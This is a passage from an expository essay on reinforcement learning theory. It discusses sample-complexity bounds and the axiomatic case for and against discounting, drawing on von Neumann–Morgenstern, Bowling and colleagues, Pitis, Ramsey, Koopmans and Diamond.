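The constants in Zurek and Chen's theorem are also large. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, a normalised error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 5.2 billion samples, compared with about 2.7 million when the constants are left out of the formula.

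Earlier guarantees of this quality did not cover agents with little data. According to *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), all previous results required at least SA/(1−γ)² samples, or 400,000 in this example. The paper lowers the threshold to about SA/(1−γ), or 4,000, which is 100 samples for each combination of state and action. No method can be sure of finding a useful policy with fewer samples than this.

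Many MDPs are easier to learn than the worst case. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) shows that about SA·B/((1−γ)²ε²) samples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a weakly communicating MDP whose spread in bias is at most B, if B is no larger than 1/(1−γ). For normalised value this becomes SA·B/ε², which doesn't depend on γ. The robot loses one reward by starting in room A instead of room B, so its spread is 1 and a more patient agent needs no more samples. The machine's spread is 100, because a working machine earns 1 per step for an average of 100 steps before it breaks down. That equals the quasi-horizon at γ = 0.99, so the machine is still as hard to learn about as the worst case.

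## Do rational preferences call for discounting?

Most of the arguments so far for a discount factor concern convenience, because it keeps values finite and makes algorithms converge. Decision theorists instead state axioms, which are conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet, and work out which formulas can represent such preferences. For finite histories, the usual axioms allow a plain sum of rewards as well as a discounted one. Discounting is required only under extra conditions on infinite histories, and the decisive ones are forms of continuity.

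### Utilities for uncertain outcomes

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found out when a single number per outcome can represent preferences under uncertainty. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
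- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. Its preferences determine this function once we choose a zero and a unit. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting tea for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of water. If we set the utility of coffee to 1 and of water to 0, tea has utility 0.6.

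For a reinforcement learning agent, an outcome can be a whole history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the four axioms are then enough, in a trivial sense, to express utility as an undiscounted sum of rewards. If each step's reward is defined as the change in utility it brings, the rewards add up to the utility of the history. But such a reward may depend on everything that happened before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need an axiom about time.

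### One more axiom for finite histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories. Their fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, gives every step t, meaning an observation and an action, a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. Putting t in front of two continuations A and B must shrink the difference between them to γ(t) times what it was. Since preferences aren't numbers, the axiom expresses this through two lotteries, between which the agent must be indifferent:

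- t followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ), otherwise B straight away
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1+γ), otherwise A straight away

If γ(t) is 1, A and B each have probability 0.5, and the agent doesn't care which of them the extra step delays. If γ(t) is 0.9, the delayed continuation needs a probability of about 0.526 to make up for the delay.

The familiar formula follows in two lines. In utilities, multiplied through by 1+γ, the indifference is

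u(tA) + γ(t)·u(B) = u(tB) + γ(t)·u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of t alone its reward, r(t). Then

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

Bowling and colleagues prove that such an r and γ exist exactly when all five axioms hold, and they also give the proof in a form for the proof checker Lean. The preferences determine the discount. For example, if one cup of coffee has utility 1 and two in a row have utility 1.9, γ for that step is 0.9.

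*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a condition under which γ equals 1. The paper first assumes memoryless preferences, meaning that adding the same step before two continuations never changes which one the agent prefers. This assumption gives a reward and a positive multiplier on the future. A stronger axiom, Additivity, sets the multiplier to 1, so utility is the plain sum of rewards. It requires that a choice between lotteries stay the same if an extra step is added before the continuation in one branch of each.

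Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and so prefers a 51% chance of A and 49% of B to the reverse. Now delay whatever comes in the 51% branch by one step. With γ = 0.9, the advantage of getting A there counts for 0.51 × 0.9 = 0.459 of the difference between A and B, against 0.49 in the other branch. The agent switches to the second lottery, which violates Additivity. For any γ below 1, some probability just above one half produces such a switch, and for any γ above 1, some probability just below one half does. So Additivity holds only if γ is 1. (The printed proof in Bowling and colleagues gets only as far as a positive multiplier in this direction, but the example completes it.)

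I see no strong reason to call either attitude irrational.

 Whether delay should matter in this way is part of the goal, and the axioms leave it open.

They do exclude some goals. A step's multiplier applies to everything that follows, so if a first coffee halves the value of a second, it must also halve the value of an umbrella handed over later, unless the record of a step includes more of the past. Limits on risk can break Independence. Suppose a courier robot can make a fast run, which delivers ten parcels and breaks one, or a careful run, which delivers four and breaks none. Its owner wants as many deliveries as possible with at most 0.5 expected breakages, and so prefers the careful run. But the owner also prefers an even chance of either run to a certain careful run, because it stays within the limit and delivers seven parcels on average. Mixing each option equally with a careful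 run has reversed the preference, which Independence forbids. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that reward can't express goals with values that the agent cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

To compare policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues use the expected total reward over the first n steps. One policy ranks at least as high as another if, from some n onward, its total is never lower. With γ = 1, this ranks a policy that earns 0.9 per step above one that earns 0.1, although both totals are infinite. It also favours the policy with the higher average reward whenever both averages exist. But some pairs of policies have no ranking, even though preferences over finite histories are complete. For example, a policy that earns 1 and 0 in alternating stretches, each twice as long as the last, keeps moving ahead of and falling behind one that earns 1/2 at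 every step.

### Endless runs and a discount that varies

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, works with infinite histories from the start. The objects of preference are "prospects", each a starting state together with a policy to follow forever. To the four axioms Pitis adds three:

- **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions:** two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
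- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks plans for the future the same way just before and just after taking an action. This is close to the time consistency that rules out abandoned plans.
- **Horizon continuity:** if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

Take a state s and an action a. By dynamic consistency, the utility before the action and the expected utility after it rank all later plans alike, including lotteries over plans. Two utility functions that do so can differ only in their zero and unit. Hence

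U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where Π is the later plan, s′ the next state, and Γ(s, a) a positive multiplier. (This Γ is not the tail sum Γ_k.) The multiplier can differ between states and actions. Quadratic weights fit the formula if the state includes the agent's age k, with k/(k+1) as the multiplier.

The proof treats the agent's own random choices as lotteries, so Independence applies to them too, and a mixture of two equally good actions can't be better than either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies Independence only to randomness in the environment, which makes the axioms compatible with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading one's choices over several actions.

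Pitis's example of preferences that no fixed γ fits has an agent walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. The utilities are:

| Course | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| From the middle, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| The same after one more step on the middle path | 70 |
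| From the high path, jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| The same after one more step on the high path | 60 |

Three states and a fixed γ cannot represent these preferences. Adding one step on the high path before a prospect worth 70 gives a prospect worth 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 70γ. Adding one step on the middle path before a prospect worth 80 gives one worth 70, so its reward must be 70 − 80γ. Dividing each reward by 1−γ gives the value of staying on that path forever. The middle path should be worth 50 less than the high path, but it is worth 10 more for every γ. With γ = 0.9, for example, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30.

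A varying multiplier solves this. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, then 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on that path forever is worth 25/(1−0.5) = 50. A step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875, which gives the required values of 70 and 0.

The multiplier may even exceed 1 for a while. Suppose that an agent on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, from where it can still get 80, and that the multiplier on the high path is 1.2. The utility U of trying to stay up satisfies

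U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

so U is 182.5. An agent that never tripped would collect an infinite weighted total, but the probability of that is zero. Earlier work by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had limited the multiplier to 1 by requiring every conceivable sequence of states and actions to have a bounded utility. Pitis objects that this includes impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which the same opening move occurs again and again.

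Fixed discounting can still describe optimal behaviour. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards that give every state its correct optimal value, by setting R(s, a) to the best utility available after taking action a in state s, minus γ times the expected best utility of the next state. At the cliff, an agent with these rewards correctly jumps down at once. The construction is of limited help to a designer because it requires already knowing the optimal utilities. It can also rank suboptimal policies incorrectly, as it does with the high and middle paths, which matters for an agent that can't find the best policy.

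Pitis notes that undiscounted rewards satisfy all seven axioms in tasks that end. In tasks that can go on forever, they can violate horizon continuity. For the earlier agent that can stay for 0 or leave for 1, staying for n steps and then leaving is worth 1 for every n, but staying forever is worth 0, so the utilities don't approach the utility of staying forever as n grows. Some discounting in the long run prevents this, but bounding the total at one doesn't.

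### Ramsey's objection and Koopmans's axioms

Economists had argued over the same choice for decades, but about generations rather than time steps. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination.

The total enjoyment of a nation that lasts forever may be infinite, so Ramsey instead minimises the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss, his name for the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment. This total is finite if the nation approaches Bliss fast enough. Under the best plan, saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money equals Bliss minus present enjoyment. In Ramsey's illustration, Bliss is 8 and a family earns £500. If it spends £200, its enjoyment is 3 and another pound would add about 1/60.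 Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, since 300/60 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admits that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

The method works for the robot that earns 0.5 per step in room A and 1 in room B. Compared with earning the best rate from the start, its total shortfall is 1 if it moves at once, 6 if it waits ten steps first, and infinite if it never moves. The first two choices have the same average reward, but their shortfalls differ because the shortfall is in effect the bias of average-reward theory with its sign reversed.

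Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), describes Ramsey's device as restricting which paths are eligible for comparison. Legg and Hutter also keep an undiscounted sum finite by restricting what it applies to. But Ramsey's ineligible paths are clearly worse than the eligible ones, so leaving them out does no harm, whereas a steady reward of 0.9 is excluded from reward-summable environments only because it lasts long enough for the total to exceed one.

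Ramsey's moral objection to discounting only partly applies to agents. The time steps in a program's run aren't people with a claim to equal treatment. But if each reward stands for a benefit to somebody, such as coffee for whoever asks next week, discounting favours the people served first.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about endless consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. A later version, which Lauwers (2014) restates in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, leads all the way to geometric discounting. It ranks every bounded stream of consumption x_1, x_2, …, without uncertainty, under five conditions:

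- Small changes, measured by the largest change in any period, have small effects on the ranking.
- Changing the first period alone can matter.
- Preferences about the first period, the first two periods, or everything after the first don't depend on what happens in the remaining periods.
- If two streams start alike, removing the first period and moving the rest forward doesn't change their ranking.
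- A stream that is at least as good in every period is at least as good overall.

The value of a stream must then be

(1−α) · [u(x_1) + α·u(x_2) + α²·u(x_3) + …]

with α strictly between 0 and 1. This is the normalised discounted value, with α as the discount factor. The fourth condition, stationarity, makes the ratio constant, because each period of delay must have the same effect. As for why α is below 1, suppose an improvement adds an amount c in the first period. Repeated in every period, it adds c + αc + α²c + …, which is infinite if α is 1 or more, yet the improved stream is still bounded and needs a finite value.

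Stationarity is a stricter condition than keeping to one's plans. An agent that uses quadratic weights keeps to its plans but violates stationarity, because the ratio between one step's weight and the next changes over time. Ramsey had already argued that a varying discount rate would make generations disagree, but he assumed that they all have the same system of preferences.

The axioms don't determine α, and small differences in α matter over long periods. Lauwers cites the example of a $1 investment that pays off after 200 periods. To be worthwhile, it must return about $16 if α is 0.9862, and $206 if α is 0.9737.

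Raising α doesn't remove every objectionable result either. In an example by Lauwers, people can live off a forest at a steady 0.25 per period, or they can take 0.1 per period for n periods and then 1 per period for the next n, which destroys the forest and leaves nothing afterwards. With α = 0.99 and n = 79, destroying the forest has a value of about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for preserving it. However close α is to 1, some n gives a similar result.

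Koopmans would have preferred to treat generations alike, but accepted discounting because of the mathematics. In his Nobel lecture he called the resulting disadvantage for distant generations "perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

### Diamond's impossibility result

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined this conflict for streams in which every period's utility lies between 0 and 1. Equal treatment requires that swapping the utilities of two periods leave a stream equally good. Sensitivity requires that an improvement in one period, with no loss elsewhere, always make a stream better. Continuity again measures the distance between two streams by their largest difference in any period. Diamond showed, in a theorem he credits to Menahem Yaari, that no complete ranking of all such streams meets the three requirements.

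A single stream is enough to show the conflict. It starts with 0 and continues in blocks that climb to 1 in ever smaller steps:

0 | 1 | 1/2, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | …

In the block with N entries, we move the final 1 to the first period, move the 0 from the first period to the start of the block, and shift the block's other entries one place later. Each period in the block now has 1/N less than before, and the first period has risen from 0 to 1. This rearranges only finitely many periods, so under equal treatment the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.

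We can repeat this with larger and larger blocks, starting from the original stream each time. The losses of 1/N shrink to zero, so the rearranged streams approach the original with its opening 0 replaced by 1. By continuity, that stream is also as good as the original. But it is better in the first period and the same in every other, so by sensitivity it is strictly better.

Discounting avoids the conflict by giving up equal treatment. Giving up continuity instead helps only to a limited extent, because Lauwers and, independently, William Zame later proved that nobody can explicitly construct a complete ranking of all such streams that combines equal treatment with sensitivity. The rule of Bowling and colleagues with γ = 1 combines the two but leaves some streams unranked.

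### The bounded sum under Diamond's conditions

The stream of climbing blocks has an infinite total, so no reward-summable environment can produce it. On streams whose total is at most 1, the plain sum ranks all streams, weights all periods equally and increases whenever any reward increases. But it isn't continuous. A stream of N rewards of 1/N approaches a stream of zeros as N grows, yet its total stays at 1. The sum therefore ranks it above a single reward of 0.5 for every N, but ranks the stream of zeros below that single reward.

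The table compares two streams for N = 100. The last column adds up the squares of the rewards.

| Stream | Largest difference from zero | Plain sum | Normalised value, γ = 0.95 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rewards of 0.01, from step 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| One reward of 1, at step 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 1 |

Small errors can add up when rewards are summed without discounting. If a program rounds every reward down to a multiple of 0.01, it rounds a thousand rewards of 0.001 to zero and loses a total of 1. With normalised discounting, errors of at most 0.01 per reward never change the value by more than 0.01.

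Bounding total reward by one removes Diamond's conflict if streams are ranked by the sum of squared rewards, but not if they are ranked by the plain sum. The sum of squares treats all periods alike, rises with every improvement and is continuous. If no reward changes by more than δ, the sum of squares changes by at most 2δ, because each stream totals at most 1. However, it strongly favors concentrated reward, so two rewards of 0.5 are worth only half as much as one reward of 1.

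Diamond also considered a weaker notion of closeness, under which streams approach a limit if each period does so separately. Bounding total reward does not help under this notion. If a single reward of 1 is moved to ever later steps, the reward in any given period eventually becomes 0, so the streams approach a stream of zeros. But equal treatment of periods makes each of these streams as good as a reward of 1 at the first step. A continuous ranking that treats periods equally therefore cannot make that reward better than nothing, whether it adds up rewards, their squares or anything else. Discounting avoids this problem because the value of the reward shrinks towards 0 as it is delayed.
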